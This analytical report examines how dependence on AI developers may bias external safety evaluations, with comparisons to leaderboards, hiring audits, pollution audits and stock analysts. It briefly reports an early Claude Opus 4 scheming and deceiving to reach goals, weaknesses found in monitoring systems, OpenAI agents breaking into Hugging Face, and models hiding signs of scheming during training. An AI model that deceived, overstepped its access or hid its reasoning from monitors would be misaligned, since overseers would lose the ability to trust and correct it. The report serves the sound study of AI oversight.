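Evaluators have criticised individual developers and continued to work with them. One of the bluntest examples is in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Apollo Research tested an early version of the model and found that it schemed and deceived people at high rates when doing so would help it reach a goal. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version internally or externally. Anthropic published the advice, reported that it had largely fixed the problem, and released a later version.

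Leicht observes that evaluators rarely give such advice on whether or how a developer should release a model, because they know they have little say in the decision. Apollo Research also risked losing income, since it generally charges for its work, but it still had early access to Claude Opus 4.6 about nine months later.

This case is limited as evidence because Apollo's advice concerned a version that Anthropic did not release, so Anthropic could publish the advice as proof that outside testing had worked. The same advice about a finished model, a week before its launch, would have hurt the company far more and might have strained the relationship more.

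METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report is a harder test, because it criticised a document that Anthropic had already published. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

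The review included small criticisms as well as large ones. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of the model, and its summary counted one person's blank answer as a "no". The formula predicts that an evaluator will drop a minor, unflattering claim like this, but METR put it in the executive summary. The mistake was easy to prove, and METR thought the survey was weak evidence anyway, so the claim was worth more than its size suggests. Together with the omissions from the *Frontier Risk Report*, this suggests that METR drops minor criticisms when it can't fully defend them, and not simply because they are minor.

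When an evaluator shows a developer its criticisms, the developer may correct its report, and the evaluator may then publish a milder review of the corrected version, so readers never learn how poor the original report was. METR also guarded against this by publishing both its original review and an updated one, recommending the original review, and explaining the differences in an appendix.

Anthropic continued to give METR access. METR published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, then described Anthropic's misalignment and research risks in further reviews that autumn. OpenAI likewise let a METR employee and an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spend three weeks looking for weaknesses in its monitoring system. They published several of the weaknesses they found in October.

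These examples show that criticism doesn't automatically end an evaluator's access, but they can't show that the risk is small. In three cases, an evaluator reported something adverse about Anthropic and continued to work with the company: Apollo's advice in 2025, the weaknesses METR found in Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026, and METR's review that May. If each case had carried a one-in-four risk of losing access, there would still have been a 42 per cent chance (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75) of keeping access in all three. The evaluators would have been right to worry beforehand, even though neither lost access. All three cases also concern one developer, and others may be less tolerant.

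No developer in these cases ended an evaluator's access because of what the evaluator had published. If one did, outsiders might not find out. A developer has no duty to explain why it did not invite an evaluator, and it can punish an evaluator without excluding it, by offering one week of testing instead of three or by withholding the version of the model without safeguards. The evaluator may also be unsure of the reason, and it would have reason to keep quiet because a public complaint would make a later invitation less likely.

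Better evidence would come from comparing reports by evaluators that depend on a developer with reports by evaluators that do not, as researchers have done in experiments with auditors in other industries. METR's record does not allow this comparison because the reports it produced without any company's involvement cover Chinese models, so a difference in tone could reflect the models rather than METR's need for access.

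### The British institute's lost access

The best-documented recent loss of access affected UK AISI, and the institute's published findings do not appear to have caused it. In early September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to the institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites reports that the White House had asked both companies to keep these models from the institute until American authorities had tested them.

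The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, according to a *Politico* report summarised in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told *Politico* that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before their developers shared them with partners. The official added that the developers were American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

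Anthropic appeared to have complied. When it announced Mythos 5.1, the company said the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to extend access to others at home and abroad. OpenAI declined to comment, so it is less clear what it did.

Nationality is a much better explanation for the institute's loss of access than its critical findings. METR, an American organisation, also criticised Anthropic, but four months after that review it published a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on the day the model came out. According to Bloomberg, the US government had blocked Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

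The dispute was brief. On 11 October, the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, so American developers could again give UK AISI early access without defying the White House. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) is a Reuters story on the reported reversal, published before the administration or the two companies had responded to Reuters.

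UK AISI is a government body that had years of experience with these models and had tested earlier ones before release. But developers had always given it access voluntarily, so it had no right to access the next one. A smaller evaluator could reasonably conclude that its own access is no more secure.

That lesson doesn't necessarily make an evaluator more timid. In the formula, δ includes the chance that the next engagement will take place. If outside events might end the relationship whatever the evaluator writes, δ falls and the evaluator has less reason to be tactful. A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 cuts the value of future engagements from 4 to 1.5, and the threshold from 1 to about 0.4.

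If evaluators came to believe that a government would restore access to those it liked, they would have reason to avoid offending the government as well as the developer. A foreign government institute might also have to consider diplomatic relations. Nothing in the reports suggests that UK AISI changed any finding to get its access back.

### The pull towards dramatic findings

Evaluators also have reasons to make their findings sound more alarming. Leicht argues that news of a frightening new ability appeals to journalists, company founders and people on social media. Evaluators therefore feel pressure to choose tests that might produce such news, and the parts of their work that produce it get the most attention.

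Leicht distinguishes tests of capability, which measure what a model can do, from tests of propensity, which measure what it is likely to do. A finding that a model can deceive its users makes a simple headline. How often it does so in ordinary use may matter more but is harder to convey. A behaviour that occurs 1 per cent of the time makes almost as good a headline as one that occurs half the time, so an evaluator gains little attention from measuring the rate carefully.

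Developers can benefit from frightening results too. If an evaluator reports that a model can plan a deception or help with a cyberattack, the developer can cite the result as a sign of the model's capability. Leicht thinks developers encourage such findings through the access they grant and the results they feature in system cards. For these claims, q may be close to zero or negative, because publishing them makes another invitation more likely.

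Attention may also bring evaluators money, though the evidence is indirect. Many donors who fund evaluations are worried about AI, and evidence of danger is a reason for them to donate more. METR raised its roughly $71 million in the same six months that it published the *Frontier Risk Report*. The timing does not show that the report attracted the money or that METR exaggerated anything to get it.

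METR's progress report to its supporters that spring leads with the *Frontier Risk Report*, calling it the most rigorous independent assessment of its kind to date, and lists a *New York Times* profile of METR among the highlights. It does not mention the silent exit or the claims that METR left out, which METR had explained in the summary of the *Frontier Risk Report*. But it does include the reassuring results, including that METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. An organisation that only wanted to alarm its donors would have had little reason to include them.

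Leicht warns that if evaluators exaggerate a model's dangers, and the developer releases it anyway and nothing goes wrong, sceptics will cite the episode when evaluators raise the next alarm. An evaluator that expects to work for many years therefore has a reason not to overstate its findings, though expecting to work that long also gives it a reason not to offend developers.

The two pressures affect different claims, so they do not cancel out. Wanting access discourages an evaluator from publishing minor or embarrassing criticisms of a named company, while wanting attention encourages it to publish striking claims about what AI can do, which companies may not mind. An evaluator that gave in to both would publish alarming findings about AI in general and mild ones about each developer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* partly fits this pattern, since it reports a grave finding about the industry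 and avoids comparing companies. METR's May review of Anthropic does not, because METR listed the company's mistakes and still agreed that the risk was very low.

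## Measured cases of selective disclosure and dependent assessors

METR's record isn't enough to determine how much its need for access affects its reports, but researchers have measured similar pressures elsewhere. Companies tested on an AI leaderboard and under a New York hiring law could choose which results to disclose. Assessors in Indian industry and on Wall Street depended on the companies they assessed.

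### Private tests on an AI leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry method, which gives each model i a strength πᵢ and puts the chance that model i beats model j at πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). A model three times as strong as its opponent should therefore win three votes in four.

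Chatbot Arena's rankings are reliable only if the votes are an unbiased sample of each model's performance. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that private testing biases the sample. A developer could enter several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels, see how each one scored, and release only the best, without the public ever seeing the other scores.

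To find the hidden entries, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 random contests from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They attributed ten private versions to Google and 27 to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for models that read images. The counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about who made it. Meta's count might also have been less unusual in a period when it wasn't preparing a release.

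Publishing only the best of several scores raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good. Each score is partly luck, and the highest is usually one of the luckier ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. The best of ten is about 1.5 above it, the best of 20 about 1.9 and the best of 50 about 2.2. The gain in points is larger when the scores are more widely spread.

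Singh and colleagues simulated the gain but reported it inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten versions in a summary in the paper and about 50 points for 20 in the main text. These figures imply standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, so they can't describe the same set of scores. The site's operators replied in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread arbitrarily. The operators estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies a standard deviation of only about 5.

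Singh and colleagues also ran a test on the real site, entering two identical copies of a small model from Cohere, the AI company where many of them worked. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was only statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer that can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. With margins of roughly 21 points either way, the highest score among 27 identical versions would be about 21 points too high.

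In practice, developers enter versions of a model that differ from each other. When Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger Cohere model on LMArena, they scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models ranked between them. Part of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality. If so, the developer has used LMArena to find its better model, which LMArena regards as a useful service.

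LMArena's strongest point is that a released model continues to collect votes, so early luck affects its score less over time. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena promised to label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived. New votes correct the released model's score, but the other versions' scores remain hidden. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, complained that LMArena's first reply didn't address these hidden scores. He thought they would help people judge how well a company was doing at building useful models.

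The version on the leaderboard may also differ from the one the public gets. Meta's entry for Llama 4 Maverick was a version customised to appeal to human voters. Willison (2025) quotes the site's statement that Meta should have made this clearer.

Developers can also use private tests to learn what voters ask. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model on different amounts of data from LMArena. On 500 prompts from the site, the win rate against a rival model rose from 23.5 per cent for the copy trained on none of this data to 49.9 per cent for the copy trained on the most. Scores on a general knowledge test did not improve. LMArena objected that an AI system, not human voters, had judged the answers.

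Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Cohere competes with the companies that Singh and colleagues criticise, and the authors say they began the study after one of Cohere's models appeared in too few contests. LMArena says that any developer may test privately, that its policy has been public since March 2024, and that Cohere itself tested nine unreleased models in early 2025. Singh and colleagues never saw the scores of Meta's private versions, so they could show how a developer might gain from choosing among private versions, but not how much Meta gained.

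Arena's rules of 30 April 2026, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allow developers to test several versions of a model privately. Once a test of a public model begins, nobody can stop it, and Arena will publish the score. A developer can withdraw an unreleased model, and Arena shares that model's results only with the developer.

### Hiring audits that nobody can find

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and post the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing the rate at which the tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but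 the city's law sets no minimum.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and look for these audits. Of 391 employers, 18 (5 per cent) had posted an audit and 13 (3 per cent) had posted the required notice telling applicants about the tool. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a similar count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

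The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. Two companies could use the same software and reach opposite answers. An employer without a visible audit might:

- have no such tool
- not know about the law
- have decided that its tool is exempt
- still be looking for an auditor
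- have done the audit and kept it private to reduce legal risk
- have sent applicants the notice by email or post
- have posted the documents somewhere hard to find

Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell whether the employer complied. The compliance rate could be anywhere from 5 per cent, if the law covered all 391 employers, to 100 per cent, if it covered only the 18 that posted audits. The students couldn't narrow that range because the city keeps no central collection of audits comparable to the FDA's files on antidepressant trials.

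Nearly all the posted audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, or employers with worse results may have kept them private. The law gives employers a reason to withhold bad results. Wright and colleagues calculate that the fines for ignoring it come to at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost far more, and a bad audit would help the plaintiffs. An employer that expects a bad result can also skip the audit.

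Even a posted audit may reveal little about how the auditor worked. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the software and what evidence to collect. Most employers rent their tools, and Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor can usually examine the vendor's system or training data.

The city's enforcement agency found far less potential non-compliance than the New York State Comptroller did at the same companies. The Comptroller reviewed the agency's work between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The agency had examined 32 companies and found one problem. In the same group, the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to AI Audits USA's *Local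 Law 144 Statistics*. These are only potential violations because an employer can still argue that the law does not cover its tool.

### Pollution auditors chosen by the polluter

In New York the employer also hires its auditor, which creates a risk of assessor shopping, where the party under assessment chooses an assessor it expects to be lenient. It doesn't need to bribe anyone or ask for a false report. Assessors learn that lenient ones get more work, and some become more lenient as a result.

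*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured the effect in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, industrial plants with high pollution potential had to commission an annual audit from a private firm. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its licence. But the plant chose and paid the auditor, and the usual price of about 24,000 rupees was well below the estimated cost of taking the measurements.

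The experiment covered 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. Duflo and colleagues randomly put about half of them under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
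- In the second year, the fund paid accurate auditors more, with fees from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, so Duflo and colleagues could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups. One of the pollutants was particulate matter, the fine particles in smoke.

| | Old system | New system |
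|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Particulate readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that the engineers found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the particulate limit, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. The auditors' reports clustered just below the limit, at between 75 and 100 per cent of it, which suggests that auditors were inventing numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

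Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that hired them. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old system. The reduction came mainly from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few plants under the old system had extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

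The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but it began at the same time for every plant under the new system. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the effects might fade over time, for instance if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

The new system did not fix missing reports. Roughly three plants in ten filed no audit each year, with no statistically significant difference between the two groups. Some of these plants were exempt or had closed, but others chose to risk a penalty, even though the law allowed the regulator to close a plant that did not file. Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old system, especially dirty plants were less likely to file.

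### Stock analysts who want to ask a question

Stock analysts advise investors on whether to buy or sell a company's shares. The company does not usually choose or pay them, but its managers can give them valuable access. Most listed companies hold a conference call after publishing their earnings, and managers decide which analysts may ask a question. Everyone on the call hears the answer, but it may be most useful to the analyst who asked, because it fills a gap in their own research.

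Mayew (2008), in *Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts during Earnings Conference Calls*, examined transcripts of American calls from 2002 to 2005. Regulation Fair Disclosure already barred companies from giving important information privately to favoured analysts, which had made the calls more valuable. Mayew found that analysts with more favourable current recommendations were more likely to ask a question, and that analysts who downgraded a company tended to get less access afterwards.

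Managers were not necessarily punishing critics, since an analyst who likes a company may follow it more closely and be keener to ask questions, while one who has just advised clients to sell may have lost interest. The transcripts do not show who was waiting to speak. Excluded analysts occasionally complain in public. In 2013 Colin Gillis, who was sceptical about Amazon's shares, told the *Seattle Times* that he could not get a question in on the company's calls.

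Later research suggests that some companies favour friendly analysts because they have bad news to hide. *Casting Conference Calls* reports that firms which disproportionately called on optimistic analysts later had more disappointing earnings and corrected their accounts more often. An investor who bet against these firms and on the others would have earned up to 1.49 per cent a month more than expected. The pattern also appeared in Britain, Canada, France and Japan. There would be little reason to expect bad news to follow if managers were simply calling on the analysts who knew the company best.

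In the formula from the previous section, q is the extra risk of losing access after an adverse claim. Mayew's findings suggest that q is above zero for stock analysts, but they don't show that analysts soften their ratings in response. An analyst could know about the risk and publish a downgrade anyway, as the analysts in Mayew's sample did.

### How far the results apply to AI evaluation

| | Who chooses the assessor? | Who pays? | Can the assessor lose access? | Can anyone check the result? |
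|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Nobody, since any visitor can vote | Voters are unpaid | Yes, if the developer withdraws an unreleased version | Partly for public models, not for private tests |
| New York hiring audits | The employer | The employer | Yes, the employer can hire someone else next year | Rarely, because the vendor holds the data |
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Yes, the plant can hire someone else | Yes, by measuring again |
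| Gujarat, new system | The researchers, at random | A central fund | No, not at the plant's wish | Yes, and engineers checked a fifth of readings |
| Stock analysts | Usually their own employer | Usually their own employer | Yes, managers can stop taking their questions | Partly, when later earnings arrive |
| AI models before release | The developer, if the evaluator agrees | Donors, governments or the developer | Yes, before the next model | Rarely, because others lack the model |

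The main similarity between the evaluation of unreleased AI models and Gujarat's old audit system is that the company being assessed chooses the assessor, so an AI developer could also shop for a lenient evaluator. But the rate of false reports in AI can't be inferred from the rate in Gujarat. Auditors there sold reports for less than the cost of the work and knew that hardly anyone would check the reports. Leading AI evaluators publish their methods and have reported adverse findings about the companies that invited them, and there is no public evidence that they invent results. Plant owners in Gujarat could also choose from dozens of audit firms, while few organisations can test the most advanced models.

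The Gujarat experiment is more informative about remedies. Duflo and colleagues argue that a central fund would do little without random assignment, because plants could still shop for favourable auditors. The same objection applies to the proposed common fund for AI evaluation. Their repeat measurements would be harder to copy in AI evaluation. A second team can sample the same chimney ten days later, but would need the developer's agreement to test an unreleased model.

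New York's 5 per cent can't be applied here either, since the two systems have different rules and different reasons for silence, but silence is hard to interpret in both. Europe's AI Code of Practice allows exceptions to outside evaluation, so a missing evaluation might be a breach or a permitted exception, and outsiders would need to see the company's reasons to know which. In most other places, a developer has no duty to invite an evaluator, so its silence can't be a violation.

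The effect of choosing among versions also applies to safety evaluations, although Chatbot Arena measures which answers people like and a safety evaluation often ends in a written judgement instead of a score. If a developer had evaluators test five versions and published only the most reassuring result, that result would reflect some luck along with any real improvement. For a dangerous ability such as hacking, the most reassuring result would be the lowest score. Readers could allow for this if they knew how many versions the evaluators had tested. Developers don't always leave out worrying results, as Anthropic showed when it published Apollo Research's warning about an early version of Claude Opus 4.

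A stock analyst whom managers ignore can still listen to the call, read the accounts and publish a rating, but an AI evaluator who isn't invited has no unreleased model to test. The evaluator would therefore have a stronger reason to be tactful if both faced the same risk of exclusion. Mayew could look for favouritism towards analysts because transcripts of the calls showed who had asked questions. Developers publish no comparable record of which evaluators asked for access and which ones got it, so nobody can yet run the same study on AI.

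## Whether the public record is a skewed sample

Published findings are a sample of everything external evaluators find, and the sample is skewed if it differs systematically from the whole. It could cover some developers, countries or types of risk more than others, cover released models more than internal ones, or include much more detail about some findings than others. There is evidence of all these kinds of skew, but nobody appears to have measured publication bias in the public record.

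### What developers cite in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, matches every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards with the organisation behind it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68 per cent were internal. The other 166 or so average about two per card.

A few outside evaluators each work with several developers, so the record depends heavily on them. If one of them uses a test that misses a danger, or demands too much proof before it criticises anyone, the fault can affect several developers' cards. But an evaluator that works with several developers has less to lose when one of them turns it away.

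These evaluators get their money largely from a small set of foundations, companies and governments, and in some cases from the developers they help to evaluate. The study found that funding was significantly more concentrated than it would be if chance alone decided who funded what. This could affect which risks evaluators study, if the main funders worry about the same ones. It doesn't show that funders influence results, since they may simply back the same few competent teams.

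The mapping covers only evaluations that developers chose to cite. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025) that it reports outside findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". The mapping can't include findings that a developer leaves out as irrelevant. Developers also run internal tests that they never cite, so the true internal share could be higher or lower than 68 per cent.

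EvalEval's *A reporting layer* shows almost the opposite pattern. Of the 134,652 reported test scores it gathers, 92 per cent come from third parties. Many of these are probably from standard benchmarks that outsiders can run on any released model. Outsiders therefore seem to produce most routine scores but a minority of the tests that developers cite when they describe a model's risks.

### Which developers and countries appear

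Outside assessment is voluntary almost everywhere, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes participation as limited to a few developers. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examines 40 technical reports that companies wrote about their own open-weight models and finds a third-party evaluation in only eight. Outsiders may have tested the other 32 models after release.

In 22 of the same 40 reports, the developer copied some or all of the scores for competing models from other reports. If a rival had published only its most flattering result, that result would appear in several documents and look better established than it was.

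Chinese developers publish few safety results of any kind. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The firm could match a published safety result to a particular model for 31 of them, and only nine of those results were available by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 releases.

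The companies may have tested those 813 models privately. The count also starts in 2021, when safety reports were less common everywhere, so it doesn't show how far Chinese companies now lag behind American ones. A fair comparison would need the same count for American releases.

Readers who look only at government tests would get a different impression, because CAISI has published mostly on Chinese models and kept most of its other evaluations private. The public record therefore has too little from Chinese developers about their own models and too little from the American government about American models. Combining companies' own results with foreign governments' tests would not produce a balanced sample, since they measure different things.

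### METR's list as a small worked case

METR publicly lists 15 evaluation reports, few enough to analyse completely. The table counts them by METR's label and by the origin of the models.

| | OpenAI or Anthropic models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership | 12 | 0 |
| No company involvement | 0 | 3 |

Seven of the partnership entries concern only OpenAI, three concern only Anthropic, and two cover both. The three reports on Chinese models, all from February to June 2025, cover DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models.

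The pattern is unlikely to be an accident. If the three "No company involvement" labels were assigned at random among the 15 entries, the chance that all three would fall on the Chinese models would be 1 in 455. The explanation may be that OpenAI and Anthropic invited METR to test their models, while anyone could download the Chinese ones.

This shows skew in coverage, but it doesn't show whether the results are skewed, because the list gives only model names, dates and labels. A researcher could read all 15 reports and classify each verdict as adverse or favourable, but if the three independent ones were harsher, the models might be the reason. Researchers could isolate the effect of partnership only if the table's two empty cells contained reports. Even one report on an OpenAI model that METR tested without OpenAI's involvement would help.

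The list can also mislead as a measure of how much testing takes place. It has nine entries for 2025 and two for 2026. METR did at least as much work on developers' models in 2026, but much of it went into company-wide risk assessments and reviews of developers' own reports, which METR lists separately.

### Internal models and neglected risks

Outside testing usually happens because a developer is about to release a model, so outside evaluators may never see a model meant only for internal use. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) explain that evaluators have typically worked through an API, which lets them send prompts and receive answers without seeing the developer's own systems.

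By September 2026, Charnock and colleagues had counted two "embedded" assessments, in which evaluators get access similar to an employee's. One was METR's three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring. In the other, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators couldn't query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

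METR has since published two more studies that relied on deep internal access, one on OpenAI's monitoring system and one on the speed of Anthropic's research. All four studies concern OpenAI or Anthropic, the two developers that appear most often on METR's list. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* also covered internal models at Google and Meta.

Outsiders who see only the finished model may also miss what happened during its training. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which OpenAI's o3 mentioned that it might be in a test in 2 per cent of cases early in one stage of training and in more than 20 per cent later. They warn that signs of scheming can increase during training and then become hidden if the model stops stating its reasoning or learns to phrase it innocently. An evaluator with access only to the final version could then honestly report that it showed no such signs.

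Outside tests also concentrate on certain risks. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, most measure what a model can do, and few examine a developer's security or internal governance. In the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), one developer's entry lists at least five outside testers that worked on biological risks, including SecureBio and the American and British government institutes. Others covered cyberattacks, deception and the automation of AI research.

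It is reasonable to test most heavily for the dangers that could kill the most people, but this means that a lack of published findings is more reassuring for some risks than for others. A reader has some grounds for reassurance if five organisations look for biological dangers and none reports any, but no grounds if there are no findings on how well a company protects its models from theft because nobody has examined it.

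### How much the reports tell their readers

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on how thoroughly they described nine aspects of the work. Each aspect received 2 for a comprehensive account, 1 for a minimal one and 0 for none. Developers wrote 13 of the reports, and METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes wrote the other seven.

| What the report should describe | Average score, 0 to 2 |
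|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Reasons for their choices | 1.10 |
| Review of the work and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Selection and payment of the evaluators | 0.15 |

The outside evaluators' reports averaged just under 1 across all nine aspects, and the developers' reports averaged 0.8. But all seven outside reports scored zero on the selection and payment of the evaluators. The only three reports that gave even minimal information on this came from developers, two from Google and one from Cohere.

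Four of the seven outside reports also scored zero on access and resources. This makes it harder to study the effect of access, because researchers need to know which tests were run with a developer's help.

The scores measure how fully a report describes a test, not how good the test was, so a careful test with a short report would score badly. Staufer and colleagues also chose the reports themselves, all from 2023 to early 2025, and evaluators may have improved since. METR's "Partnership" labels and its notes on developers' review rights now provide some of the missing information.

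Detail also varies between reports from the same company. Four Google DeepMind reports in the sample scored between 0.56 and 1.44. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three leading developers' reports on tests for chemical and biological misuse, and finds that each contained useful details the other two lacked. A reader trying to judge which of the three models was safest would therefore be comparing different kinds of information.

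Uneven detail would contribute to publication bias if developers and evaluators described adverse findings more vaguely than favourable ones. None of these studies tested for that. Researchers would have to score the detail given for each finding and compare the scores for adverse and favourable findings.

### What 211 adverse findings in 1,120 can show

The largest count of outside findings is in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center that Stephen Casper and three colleagues published on 18 November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings in them, an average of two and a half per report.

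Casper and colleagues classed 211 of the findings as adverse. To qualify, a finding had to be empirical, concern an identifiable model or developer, and point to something that might pose a credible safety hazard under the developers' published safety frameworks.

The 211 adverse findings show that evaluators and developers make some bad news public. These findings are 19 per cent of the total, but the true rate of adverse results could be much higher or lower.

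The count draws only on published reports, so it leaves out every finding that a developer blocked or an evaluator dropped. Even if the other 909 findings were all favourable, the bias formula gives a true rate of adverse findings of 19 per cent only if adverse and favourable findings were equally likely to be published. If adverse findings were half as likely to be published, the true rate would be 32 per cent. If they were twice as likely, perhaps because evaluators prefer the dramatic findings that Leicht describes, it would be 10 per cent.

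The other 909 findings were not all favourable, however. A finding could fall outside the adverse group because it was about testing methods, because the report didn't identify the developer, or because it concerned a harm that developers' safety frameworks don't cover. Companies can't easily dismiss the 211 adverse findings as irrelevant, because the definition uses the industry's own standards. But this also means that developers' decisions about which risks to include in their frameworks affect the count.

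The share of findings that are adverse can also differ from the share of tests that went badly. Suppose evaluators run ten tests and five go badly. Each of those five produces a report with one adverse finding and three neutral ones, while each of the other five produces a single favourable finding. Five of the 25 findings are adverse, or 20 per cent, although half the tests went badly.

The totals combine work done with and without developers' cooperation, so the adverse share in each group would be more informative than the overall share. If independent evaluators had produced nearly all of the 211, the findings that needed a developer's approval would deserve a closer look. That would not prove the public record is skewed, because the two groups of evaluators test different models in different ways.

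Casper and colleagues focused mainly on what happened after publication. Of 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk, 154 had no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and linked to the finding. A company that quietly fixed a problem would count as not having responded, and the figure does not measure how many findings stayed private.

The research on this subject comes from a small group of people. Casper also co-wrote *Audit Cards* and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which both call for evaluators to disclose more. The three studies are therefore less independent of one another than they look, though this doesn't make their counts wrong.

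### Comparing findings on the same model

Researchers could look for skew in results by finding models that evaluators have tested twice, once under an agreement that required the developer's consent to publish and once independently. Suppose they find 20 such models and the two verdicts differ on eight. In seven of those eight cases, only the independent report is adverse. If the consent requirement made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of at least seven out of eight going this way would be about 3.5 per cent. The researchers would therefore have fairly good evidence that the requirement makes a difference.

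A difference between the findings of evaluators who work with a developer and those of independent testers could arise because they tested different versions of a model. Evaluators who work with a developer often receive a version without safeguards, while independent testers usually get the public version. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that testing the version without safeguards measures a model's dangerous abilities, while testing the public version measures its safeguards. SecureBio's contrasting results for the two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore count as a disagreement even if nobody had softened their findings.

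This difference in access could also hide publication bias. Tests without safeguards tend to reveal more dangerous abilities, so reports that need consent should look more severe. If developers removed some adverse findings, the reports might look only as severe as those that don't need consent.

Scores can also differ because of how the test was set up. EvalEval compared groups of reported scores that differed in test setup and found that 475 of 2,761 groups (17 per cent) diverged. When the scores came from different parties, the figure was 21 per cent. An outsider whose score differs from the developer's may therefore just have used different settings. It is often impossible to check, because 78 per cent of the results in the collection are reported without at least one detail of the setup, most often the maximum answer length.

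The independent testers may also be a different sort of organisation. Some may want publicity, and others may have chosen a model because they already suspected a problem.

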